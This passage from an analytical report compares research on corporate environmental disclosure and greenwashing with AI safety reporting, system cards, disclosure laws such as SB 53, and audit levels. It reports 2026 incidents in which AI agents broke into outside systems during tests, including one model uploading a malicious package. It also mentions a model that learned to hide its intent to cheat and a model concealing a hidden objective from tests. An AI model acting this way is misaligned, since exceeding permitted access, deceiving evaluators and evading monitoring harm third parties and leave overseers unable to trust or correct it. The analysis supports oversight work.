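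These results don't show that joining the registry made companies pollute more. The participants tended to be large companies facing growing demand, which would have raised their emissions anyway. Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih (2011), who evaluated the same programme's effect on industrial companies, point out that the reasons a company joins may also affect its results. Comparing a participant's report with its own emissions avoids this problem, so that comparison is the more convincing part of the study.

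In their 2014 paper, Kim and Lyon looked more closely at 54 participants between 1995 and 2003. They measured exaggeration as

(reported cut − actual cut) / reported cut

A company that reported cutting 100,000 tonnes but cut only 60,000 would score 40%. If it had cut 150,000, it would score −50%, because it understated its cut. Many companies understated their cuts, which Kim and Lyon call "brownwashing". They suggest that managers worried about shareholders who saw environmental spending as a waste of money. Understatement was more common in states that had deregulated electricity, where companies faced more pressure from investors.

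Growing companies exaggerated more, probably because they needed permits and goodwill from regulators to expand. Outside scrutiny weakened this effect. In a state with average membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, the effect of growth on exaggeration was just over a third as large as in a state with no members.

The average exaggeration was only 2.5% and the median 5.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier findings. The early version of the study found that most reports of cuts came from companies whose emissions had risen, which would put their exaggeration above 100%. The later paper counts only cuts at companies' own facilities and has fewer observations, which may explain part of the difference. The registry is therefore good evidence that loose rules let companies report cuts while their total emissions rise, but weaker evidence of how much a typical participant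 exaggerated.

In 2006 the Department of Energy revised the rules to require company-wide reporting, but it suspended the programme in 2011 after budget cuts. In 2025 it proposed to rescind the rules on reporting, certification and independent verification. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, supports the proposal in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025). At the EPA workshop, Lyon said the worst outcome of such a registry would be for its reports to persuade the government that industry had already acted.

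### Whether cleaner companies disclose more

Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008) found in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* that companies with better environmental performance disclosed more, as signalling theory predicts. They studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries, judging performance by toxic emissions and waste treatment. They used an index based on the GRI guidelines to score what each company chose to disclose in its environmental reports and on its website.

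Charles Cho and Dennis Patten had found the opposite in 2007. They grouped companies of similar size by whether their industry was environmentally sensitive and whether their environmental record was better or worse, then compared their environmental disclosures, leaving out those about lawsuits. Worse performers disclosed more, as legitimacy theory predicts. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of earlier studies covering 2,672 companies and found no overall association between disclosure and environmental performance. The result did not change over time as environmental regulation grew stricter.

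The findings conflict partly because researchers counted different things. Clarkson and colleagues gave companies credit for detailed information in separate environmental reports. In an earlier study of 131 companies, Patten counted environmental disclosures in annual reports to shareholders. A company with a contaminated site may have to tell shareholders about the clean-up costs, so a worse record can lead to more disclosure even when the company isn't trying to improve its image.

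Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most* reports that companies that disclosed because of bad press tended to add "soft" information, which is hard to check. Both theories could then be right, because good performers may publish more facts that readers can check while criticised companies publish more assurances.

The results also depend on which companies are studied. Clarkson and colleagues studied only heavily polluting industries, while Patten found that the link between poor performance and disclosure was stronger in other industries. A chemical company attracts attention whatever its record, so a bad year may change its reports less than it would change a retailer's.

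Researchers also define good performance differently. Suppose one factory produces 1,000 tonnes of toxic waste and recycles 900, while another produces 50 and recycles 10. The larger factory ranks first by recycling rate (90% against 20%) but second by the amount of waste left over (100 tonnes against 40). A review, *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, examines such inconsistent measures as a possible cause of the conflicting results.

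Differences in how the studies measured performance can't fully explain their conflicting results, though. Cho and colleagues describe a study of 198 companies that used the share of toxic waste recycled and found that better performers disclosed more. Another study, of 74 companies, used the share disposed of, which is nearly the same measure in reverse, and found that better performers disclosed less. Clarkson also worked on a later study of 51 Australian companies, which found that worse performers disclosed more.

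An average of zero can also hide a real pattern. Cho and colleagues cite two studies in which the best and worst performers both disclosed more than those in the middle. If companies ranked from worst to best disclosed 10, 6, 4, 6 and 10 facts, a straight line fitted to the results would be flat. A researcher looking only for a steady rise or fall would miss the relationship between performance and disclosure.

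### Measuring selective disclosure

A count of facts treats a minor pollutant and a company's worst one as equally important. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a study they published with a third researcher, Zhou, in 2016, use a measure that avoids this:

selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of environmental damage those indicators cover

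Suppose ten indicators are relevant to a company and it discloses eight, which account for 30% of the damage it does. Its score is the share of indicators disclosed minus the share of damage they cover, or 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The report looks 80% complete but omits 70% of the damage. If the eight indicators covered 95% of the damage, the score would be −0.15. A positive score means the company disclosed its less harmful effects more fully than its worst ones.

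The measure misses some kinds of nondisclosure. A company that discloses nothing scores zero, the same as one that discloses everything. A cement company that discloses only its greenhouse gases, one indicator out of ten, could cover 70% of its damage and score −0.6. Marquis and Toffel repeated their analysis without the companies that disclosed nothing and got nearly the same results.

They applied the measure to 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively. On average, neither the number of environmental groups in a country nor its civil liberties made a difference. But the most damaging companies were especially unlikely to disclose selectively where there were more of these groups or where citizens had more freedom to criticise. This fits Lyon and Maxwell's model.

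Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange also disclosed less selectively, with an average score of about −0.11, compared with −0.05 for the rest. Both scores are below zero, so the average company in each group disclosed the more damaging part of its record more fully than the less damaging part. Corporate reporting looks better here than the word "greenwashing" suggests.

This study used a weaker benchmark than Kim and Lyon did. Its damage figures came from Trucost, a research company that estimated each company's pollution instead of measuring it. Trucost multiplied a company's revenue in each line of business by the industry's typical pollution per dollar, based partly on the Toxics Release Inventory and similar registers abroad, and then put a price on the harm. A clean steelmaker and a dirty one with the same sales could therefore receive the same damage figure.

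The main result may also partly reflect how the score is calculated. In some of the most damaging industries, greenhouse gases account for most of the harm, and many companies already report them. A company in one of these industries that reports its greenhouse gases gets a low score even if it gives little thought to candour. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for broad industry groups, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

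Gomes, Marsat and colleagues (2024), in *Does religiosity influence corporate greenwashing behavior?*, later used the same measure for 601 American companies. They counted any positive score as greenwashing, a strict test because a company could score slightly above zero without trying to mislead anyone. Companies in more religious counties disclosed less selectively, which the researchers attribute to managers there avoiding risk. If they are right, managers see selective disclosure as risky because they might get caught.

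### What AI has instead of a register

No AI developer has to publish anything like a Toxics Release Inventory filing. An equivalent would require every developer to count the same dangerous events in the same way and publish the totals, whatever its system cards contained. Kim and Lyon could calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burned, but researchers cannot calculate how dangerous a model is from the computing power used to develop it.

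Without such data, researchers can calculate only half of the selective disclosure measure for AI. They can count how many relevant subjects a system card covers, much as the Foundation Model Transparency Index does, but they can't calculate what share of the danger those subjects represent, because there is no agreed way to weigh a model's skill at hacking against its tendency to deceive.

System cards can have the same weakness as the voluntary registry. Suppose a developer reports that a new model gives 40% fewer dangerous answers per thousand requests than the previous one. If requests double, the total number of dangerous answers rises by 20%. The improvement is real, but a reader who sees only the rate can't tell that the total has gone up.

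Outsiders must therefore rely on outside evaluators, incident reports and leaks. Evaluators depend on the access a developer gives them. Incident reports cover only the failures that someone noticed, and the reports that California's law requires go to officials in confidence. Leaks can reveal what a company wanted to hide, but the leaker chooses what to release, so a leak can be as selective as a system card.

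Calamai and colleagues propose that researchers build a collection of greenwashing cases from the findings of courts, regulators and investigative journalists. A similar collection could work for AI safety claims. California's case against OpenAI might be an early entry, because a court could establish both what the company told the public and what it did.

### The 2026 incidents

In 2026, models from several developers broke into real outside systems during tests. These incidents are the closest thing AI has to an outside check on developers' accounts of their own safety. The first to become widely known was the attack on Hugging Face by agents running on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had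 broken into three companies' systems, and Google confirmed that its models had entered companies' systems during tests.

OpenAI's experimental models had no system card to compare with the attack. The closest substitutes are the general assurances about OpenAI's testing that California cites in its lawsuit. If the court accepts the state's description of those assurances, they were badly wrong, because OpenAI did not itself discover the attack.

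Reports can also leave out a serious risk even when their scores are accurate, as Anthropic's incidents show. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A system card can give a model's score on a hacking test without showing whether the developer had properly sealed off the test. The score could be accurate even if the model had attacked a real company during the test. The incidents don't prove that any published score was false.

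Who discovered an incident also matters, because a company can't disclose what it doesn't know. OpenAI didn't notice the attack, so its monitoring failed before disclosure became an issue. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents but not a separate one that UK government testers reported, so some of the evidence has already come from outsiders.

OpenAI made the attack public within weeks, although no disclosure rule required it to. That was quick compared with yearly sustainability reports. But Constantin also reports that OpenAI's agents had been involved in a months-long breakout before they attacked Hugging Face, so disclosure took much longer if measured from the start of that breakout. Anthropic released its accounts in stages between 30 July and 9 September. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted other developers to search their own records or to publish what they already knew, but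 we can't determine which from the timing alone.

The companies often published unflattering accounts afterwards. Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, but outsiders have to rely on the company for that conclusion. OpenAI began to rewrite its safety rules after the attack.

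These disclosures are more candid than the reports in the voluntary greenhouse gas registry, which let companies present rising emissions as progress. But the developers may have had little choice but to disclose, because Hugging Face knew about the attack and could have announced it, and other people might have found a malicious package in a public repository. OpenAI's paper on models that learned to hide their intention to cheat is stronger evidence of candour, because no outsiders had witnessed that behaviour.

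A few cases are enough to show that a type of failure is possible. These show that precautions at more than one company did not reliably contain models during tests. They also show that a developer can lose control of a model without noticing, so its own report of no incidents is limited reassurance.

The same cases can't show how often tests go wrong or which developer is safest. If one developer has four incidents and discloses all of them, while another has ten and discloses one, the more careful and open company looks four times worse. The cases also can't show that system cards are generally misleading, because nobody selected these incidents as a fair sample of what the cards describe. Sustainability researchers had legal filings from hundreds of companies and still disagreed about whether cleaner companies disclose more.

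OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would improve the evidence a little. According to Constantin, the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. The proposal would limit these incidents to conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That covers the attack on Hugging Face, but might not cover a malicious package uploaded to a repository that accepts contributions from anyone. Even with a broader definition, developers would also need to report how many tests they ran, because three escapes in ten tests is a much higher rate than three in ten thousand.

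## What compulsory reporting changed in company behaviour

Comparing a company's reports with its conduct can show whether the reports are accurate, but not whether reporting changed the conduct. To test this, researchers study laws that required some companies to report but not other, similar ones. Most of these studies find that companies improved the figures they had to publish, typically by 7% to 16%. In some cases the improvement faded, or companies moved the harm to places the law didn't cover.

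### How the comparison works

Emissions rise and fall for many reasons, such as recessions and fuel prices, so a fall after a new law may have nothing to do with the law. Researchers therefore compare the change at companies the law covers with the change at similar companies it doesn't cover, a method called difference in differences.

Suppose the average company covered by a reporting law emitted 200,000 tonnes a year before the law and 170,000 tonnes after it, a fall of 15%. Over the same period, the average emissions of companies outside the law fell by 5%, from 300,000 tonnes to 285,000. If the covered companies had also cut their emissions by 5%, they would have averaged 190,000 tonnes. They actually averaged 20,000 tonnes less, so the estimated effect of the law is a cut of about 10.5%.

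The estimate is right only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the law. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups followed the same trend in the years before it. Even if they did, something else may have affected one group just as the law took effect.

### Carbon reporting in Britain

In 2013 the UK began to require listed British companies to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) measured the result using data from the EU's emissions trading system, under which factories must hold permits for the greenhouse gases they emit and accredited outsiders verify the amounts. The EU had published these figures for each site since before the British law, so the study did not have to rely on the companies'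 new reports.

One study compared 24 British companies with 104 listed companies in other western European countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others. Their emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so they hadn't simply produced less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

The British law made very little new information public. Anyone could already have calculated a company's total emissions by looking up which factories it owned and adding up their emissions, and more than two-thirds of the British companies were already answering CDP's questionnaire. The law put a single total in a document that investors already read, and that seems to have been enough to change what companies did.

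But the British companies kept their lead for only about two years before the two groups converged. With only 24 companies covered, a few unusual ones could also have influenced the average. The result also depends on how the researchers treated closures. They left out sites that shut down, reasoning that companies rarely close a factory because of a reporting rule. When they counted temporary shutdowns, the estimated cut rose to between 17% and 19%.

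*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated that the same law cut emissions by about 16%. That estimate used figures companies gave to CDP and estimates by private data firms, so the 8% based on verified emissions is more reliable.

### The American greenhouse gas programme

The EPA has required large American industrial plants to report their greenhouse gas emissions since 2010. In its first year the programme covered more than 6,200 plants, which produced roughly half of the country's emissions. The plants began measuring in January 2010, but the EPA did not publish the figures until January 2012. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) used this delay to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them.

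Tomar compared the American plants with Canadian ones, the largest of which had been reporting since 2004. After the American plants' emissions figures were published, their emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian plants'. Tomar found no significant fall while the American plants were measuring their emissions but reporting them only to the EPA. This second finding is less certain because Tomar had to estimate the plants' emissions for 2008 and 2009, which nobody had measured.

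The readers who mattered most seem to have been managers of competing plants. A manager who knows how much cement a local competitor makes can work out from its published emissions whether the competitor burns less fuel per tonne. Tomar calls this benchmarking and offers several pieces of evidence for it. After publication, the spread of emissions among plants in the same industry shrank by 20% to 31%. Plants that looked worse than their peers in the published data later made larger cuts. Tomar could predict those cuts from the figures public at the time, but not from more recent figures that competitors couldn't yet see. Companies that often looked up their rivals' financial filings also cut emissions more than those that didn't.

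The effect was larger for plants whose senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that managers were worried about future laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public. When the EPA proposed the programme, it received 766 letters about reporting emissions from burning fuel. Most came from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive, and none came from investors.

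Tomar's main estimate covers only the first two years after publication, although the result held when the data were extended to 2016. Canadian plants make up only a tenth of the sample, and the study leaves out power stations. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same programme and found that the companies it covered improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to output) more than other companies did, but did not reduce their total emissions more. Tomar looked at individual plants and Bauckloh and colleagues looked at whole companies, so both could be right if companies cut emissions at some plants and raised them at others.

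NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarises a study by Yang, Muller and Liang, who found that emission rates fell by 7% at the large power plants that had to report their emissions. Plants that emitted less than 25,000 tonnes a year were exempt. Companies that owned plants of both sizes seem to have moved production to the small ones, where emission rates rose by 25% to 56%.

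Suppose a company's large plant emits 100,000 tonnes and its small one emits 20,000. A 7% cut at the first saves 7,000 tonnes, and a 25% rise at the second adds 5,000. The programme's figures would show the whole saving, but the company's emissions would have fallen by only 2,000 tonnes.

### Mine safety records

American mine owners have long had to report safety information to a federal agency, which puts the records on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made owners registered with the SEC repeat the information in their financial reports. It also made them file a separate notice with the SEC whenever an inspector found an imminent danger. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the mines of these owners with mines whose owners were not registered with the SEC.

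Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that requiring owners to publish the same facts again reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. The study covered 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Citations partly reflect how strict the inspectors are, and injury figures depend on owners reporting honestly. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, it is reassuring that both fell by similar amounts.

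Investors responded more strongly when safety information was repeated in an SEC filing. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when an owner disclosed an imminent danger in a filing as when the notice appeared only on the safety agency's website. The typical fall in share price after a citation was also 1.4 percentage points larger. Christensen and colleagues call SEC filings "the billboards of the financial community". Many investors probably never looked at the safety agency's site or couldn't make sense of it.

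### Broader mandates in China and Europe

China's 2008 rule was much broader than the British, American and mining rules, which each required specific figures. It required companies in two stock market indices, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen, to publish reports on corporate social responsibility (CSR), an older name for much of what investors now call ESG. It did not require them to spend anything on CSR.

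*The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) found that companies required to publish CSR reports became less profitable than companies that were not. Industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide also fell in the cities where the requirement covered the most companies. According to HKUST's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), the study compared the years before and after the requirement, from 2006 to 2011. The HKUST piece explains that the reports helped government watchdogs and campaigners put pressure on companies.

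The pollution result is less direct than the British one because Chen and colleagues measured pollution by city. Other factories in the same cities may account for some of the fall, and local officials may have tightened their own rules at the same time. The global financial crisis, which began in the middle of the period, would also distort the profit result if it hurt the large companies in the indices more than the companies outside them.

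Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, studied the EU's first directive, the NFRD, and found that companies within its scope increased their CSR activities before they had to report. This is plausible because managers who knew in 2015 that a report was due for 2017 had two years to start activities they could include. A study that treats 2016 as the last year unaffected by the directive would therefore miss part of the response.

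A company can increase its CSR activity, for example by adopting a human rights policy or starting a recycling scheme, without doing much less harm. Outsiders also learn about many of these activities from the company's own publications. The NFRD study is therefore good evidence that companies acted, but weaker evidence about the results than a study of verified emissions.

It is too early to make a similar comparison for the CSRD, since companies published the first reports only in 2025. Researchers could study the effect of ending the requirement by comparing companies that Omnibus I exempts with those that still have to report, but many exempt companies will stop publishing the figures needed. Outside data, like the verified emissions that Downar and colleagues used, would fill this gap only for heavy industry.

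The American programme may end in the same way, since the EPA has proposed to stop most of its greenhouse gas reporting. Columbia Law School responded that the programme's original rule called for continuing disclosure so that the public could follow trends at individual plants. If the EPA goes ahead, researchers will lose much of the data they need to see whether emissions rise again.

### Costs and displaced harm

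In these studies, companies' responses to the rules cost more than writing the reports. Productivity at the SEC-registered mines fell by 0.9% relative to other mines. American companies with plants in the greenhouse gas programme raised their capital spending by 2.5% of their assets, relative to Canadian companies, although their gross margins did not change significantly. Chinese companies lost some profit. A government may accept these costs in return for safer mines and cleaner air, but they are a reason to expect resistance.

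Companies can also improve a published figure by moving the harm elsewhere, as the power companies seem to have done. The British law left out Scope 3 emissions, which average 11.4 times Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined, according to a CDP estimate cited in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*. A manufacturer that stops making steel parts and buys them from abroad will report lower Scope 1 emissions even if the supplier's furnace is dirtier.

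How often this happens is unclear. Tomar found that the American cuts were concentrated in industries that can't easily move production, such as cement, which is evidence against offshoring as the main explanation. Tan, Luo and Su compared several countries in *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* and found that compulsory disclosure also reduced Scope 3 emissions. That is encouraging, but companies often estimate Scope 3 emissions from industry averages, so the figures may not reflect a switch to a dirtier supplier.

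A company may also neglect one problem to improve its figures on another. China later required some companies to report what they did to reduce poverty. *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, by Jiang, Kang and colleagues, found that these companies spent more on reducing poverty but also polluted more. The rise in pollution was concentrated in companies that were short of money or faced strong competition. These companies presumably paid for the anti-poverty work by spending less on pollution control.

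### When mandates worked

Compulsory reporting worked most clearly when companies had to report something countable, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or the number of injured miners. These figures mean roughly the same thing at every company, so readers can compare them across companies and years. If a company only has to describe its approach to climate risk, it can use boilerplate, and American sustainability reports became longer and vaguer as more companies published them.

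This evidence comes mostly from mandates to report things that are easy to count, because researchers can estimate an effect only where they have a reliable number. We know much less about mandates for narrative reports, though China's rule suggests that a broad report can also have some effect, at least where the government is paying attention.

Comparability also depends on how complex the companies are. In Britain, companies that had many sites, worked in several industries or operated largely abroad cut their emissions less than simpler companies. Downar and colleagues suggest that cuts are harder to find and organise in a complicated business. In the American programme, many plants had to report on individual boilers and furnaces, which probably made benchmarking possible. A rival would learn very little about how to improve from a single total for a conglomerate.

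Finally, reporting changes company behaviour only if someone can use the information. For the mines it was investors, who could sell their shares. For American factories it was managers at competing companies and, less directly, legislators. In none of these studies did the effect depend on many ordinary people reading the reports. When Tomar wrote, the EPA had not fined anyone under its programme, although it could charge up to $37,500 for each day of a violation. It did check the figures electronically and question plants about anything odd.

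### What carries over to AI

AI safety reports meet these conditions only in part. The readers most likely to act on them are other developers, who have the expertise to understand a rival's system card and a commercial reason to study it. If one developer describes a test that found a serious weakness, its competitors can run the same test on their own models. This resembles the benchmarking that Tomar observed, and it doesn't require the public to read a long technical document.

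But developers would need comparable figures. An American cement maker could see how much carbon dioxide a competitor's kiln emitted. A developer learns little from reading that a rival's safeguards blocked 98% of dangerous requests unless both companies tested with the same requests and tried about as hard to get round the safeguards. A common test would help, though developers might then improve their scores on it and neglect other dangers, as the Chinese companies neglected pollution.

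The British and mining laws also worked by bringing already public facts to new readers. SB 53 does less of this, because it requires large developers to keep publishing safety frameworks and system cards on their websites, where most had already published them. A closer equivalent to the mining rule would require listed developers to report safety incidents in their financial filings. Investors would then see the incidents, but would respond mainly to those that threatened the company's value.

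Reports under the EU's code go mainly to the AI Office, not the public. Tomar found that plants did not cut emissions when they reported only to the EPA, which is a reason to doubt that confidential reports change much on their own. The comparison is imperfect, because the EPA was collecting data for possible future rules, while the AI Office can already demand changes and impose fines. If it uses those powers, it may be able to change company behaviour without public scrutiny.

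AI developers can already move risks out of scope. They can keep a powerful model for internal use, so that SB 53 doesn't require a public report on it. They could also train a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, much as power companies could shift production to plants below the 25,000-tonne threshold. Using fewer operations would limit a developer trying to build the most capable model, but less so as developers learn to get more from the same computing power.

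Even a successful reporting mandate might not reduce AI risk enough. Cutting emissions by 8% is useful because each tonne avoided reduces the harm a little. If a reporting law cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 8%, most of the danger would remain. The evidence from sustainability reporting therefore supports adding disclosure to direct safety requirements more than it supports replacing them with disclosure.

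### What a study of the AI laws would need

Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on SB 53 or the EU's code. The closest is Zhu's small comparison of framework revisions before and after SB 53 took effect, but it had no control group of developers the law didn't cover.

A proper study would first need an outcome measured the same way before and after the law, preferably by someone other than the developer. Researchers could give each model a fixed set of dangerous requests and record how often its safeguards fail, then have skilled testers spend the same number of hours on each model trying to get round the safeguards. They could also count how many days outside evaluators had with each model before release. Counting the pages or subjects in system cards would show only that developers had complied.

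Researchers can still test an old AI model if they can get access to it, whereas nobody can go back and measure what a factory emitted in 2008. They could therefore build a record now of how models behaved before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. They would have to do it soon, because developers retire old models and change the safeguards around those they still offer. The record should start well before that date, since developers may have prepared for the law early, as European companies did for the NFRD.

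System cards are also harder to compare over time because each one usually describes a new product, whereas Downar and colleagues could follow the same factory for ten years. A new model may be safer than the last because of a law, or because its developer found a better training method that it would have used without the law. It may also look more dangerous only because it is more capable. Researchers would need to compare models with similar abilities, or at least adjust for the difference.

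The hardest part is finding a comparison group. The main options all have serious problems:

| Comparison | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Developers above and below $500 million in revenue | Follows the line drawn in SB 53 | Few small companies train frontier models |
| One developer's models above and below 10^26 operations | Same company and staff | The models may share safeguards |
| Catastrophic risks and risks the act leaves out | Same model and release date | Developers may move effort from one to the other |
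| States with earlier and later laws | Starting dates differ | Developers release the same models in every state |

Comparing risks within the same model is probably the best of these, but researchers would have to report the change in each risk separately. Suppose that after the law a developer's score on preventing biological misuse rises by 10 points, while its score on avoiding harmful medical advice falls by 5. Difference in differences would give an effect of 15 points. If the developer had moved staff from medical advice to biology, 5 of those points would be harm the law had caused.

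The small number of developers limits any comparison between companies. Suppose a law covers three of six developers, and those three all improve more than the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so if the law had no effect and every ranking were equally likely, this would happen one time in 20. With two covered developers out of four, it would happen one time in six. The comparison is even weaker for real laws, because they cover the largest developers, which differ from the rest in many other ways.

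The Illinois law may offer the best opportunity to measure what AI reporting laws achieve, because its yearly audits don't begin until January 2028. Researchers have about a year before then to record how developers test their models and how well the safeguards work. The comparison group still wouldn't be ideal, since the audits will cover every large developer that operates in the state. But if developers improved at the same time on the subjects auditors check and not on others, and the improvement did not fade after two years, that would be better evidence than anyone has now.

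## Auditors, raters and regulators as checks on reports

For many years, sustainability reports have had the kind of outside check that Illinois plans for AI developers. Auditors examine a company's figures, rating agencies compare companies, and regulators can punish companies that mislead. All three have weaknesses that will probably carry over to AI. Auditors will also have a harder task with AI, because nobody has agreed on what they should measure.

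### What an auditor's opinion is worth

Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how much the auditor checks and in what the auditor concludes. With reasonable assurance, the level a financial audit gives, the auditor states an opinion on whether the company prepared its information, in all material respects, according to the standard it used. With limited assurance, the auditor says only whether anything came to their attention that suggests it did not. The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, describes limited assurance as "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance in its *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025).

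For limited assurance of the emissions total of a carmaker with 40 factories, an auditor might ask how staff compiled the total, compare it with last year's and follow up anything odd. For reasonable assurance, the auditor might also trace the figures for a sample of factories back to gas meters and fuel invoices. If one factory left the same boiler out of its figures every year, the total would look normal and a limited-assurance auditor would probably miss the error.

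According to the IAASB, most jurisdictions that require assurance, or soon will, planned to start with limited assurance and move to reasonable assurance later. The EU had the same plan until the European Parliament and Council dropped it in Omnibus I to avoid raising companies' costs. Accountancy Europe now expects assurance to stay at the limited level "for the foreseeable future" (*Omnibus explained*, 2026).

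Europe will have no common standard even for limited assurance until the Commission adopts one. The European Parliament and Council partly blamed the missing standard for companies' complaints about how their auditors worked. Without clear rules, one auditor may ask for more than the law requires, to be safe, while another asks for less. Two reports with the same label can therefore receive quite different checks.

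Financial auditing has a much longer history, which gives reasons for caution about any level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues write that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that the public has long expected more of auditors than auditors promise. An auditor also has a strong reason not to upset a client that pays it large fees. Brundage and colleagues report that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before Enron's accounting fraud came to light.

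### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues adapt these ideas to AI developers. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how thoroughly an auditor investigated and what the auditor had to take on trust.

| Level | Length | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents | Glaring gaps in safeguards; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
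| 2 (moderate) | Months | Part of the model's internal workings; records; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models and all relevant decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
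| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections of hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles limited assurance for a sustainability report, because there could still be problems that the auditor did not find. At level 2, the auditor could say that they had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

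Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. They are very unsure about the costs. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a bigger market for audits.

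Cost is still a weaker objection to auditing large AI developers than it was to reasonable assurance in Europe. A $1 million audit would cost less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer that counts as large under SB 53. The EU was considering reasonable assurance for thousands of companies, many of which were far less profitable than a leading technology firm and much less able to cause a catastrophe.

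A more serious problem is that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. Developers keep many versions of their models, including experimental ones and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a favourable audit of the public product is little evidence about the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental OpenAI models, so a level 1 audit of a released OpenAI model could have been accurate and still given no warning of the attack. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

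### Who tests models now

At the start of 2026, a few specialist organisations did most of the outside testing, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can, which Brundage and colleagues call "black-box" access. Some also saw a model's written reasoning or a version without safeguards, but almost none saw training data or the model's internal workings.

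Evaluators often had only days with a model and rarely more than a few weeks. Some found that a developer had changed the model during the test, which made their earlier results useless. Companies often refused to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions, so a later model might do well only because it had seen the questions before.

Most of these evaluators depend on developers for access, and some depend on them for money. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position, but a developer can punish an AI evaluator more easily because a listed company must have its accounts audited by someone, while an AI developer outside Illinois can usually forgo external evaluation.

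To reduce this dependence, Brundage and colleagues propose that someone other than the developer should pay the auditor at level 3 and above. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, and they want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Auditors would then infer bad news from such a refusal, as Grossman's buyers do from silence.

Evaluators' access has improved in places. METR's 2026 assessment of internal models at four developers went well beyond testing a public product, but the developers took part by choice. Evaluators have a reason to be tactful when a company can decline the next assessment.

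### What testing behaviour cannot show

Better access to a model's answers may not be enough to verify claims about its safety. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides its objective during a test produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective.

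Ordinary faults are different because testing can show that they are rare. Suppose a model fails at random, at the same rate in tests as in use. If it passes all of 1,000 tests, we can be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time, because a model that failed 0.3% of the time would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one of them. Passing more tests would lower this limit.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If such a model always behaves well when tested, a perfect score leaves the chance at 10%, however many tests we run. If half of such models would fail at least one test, a perfect score lowers the chance to about 5%. The result depends almost entirely on how well a deceptive model can recognise a test, which we don't know.

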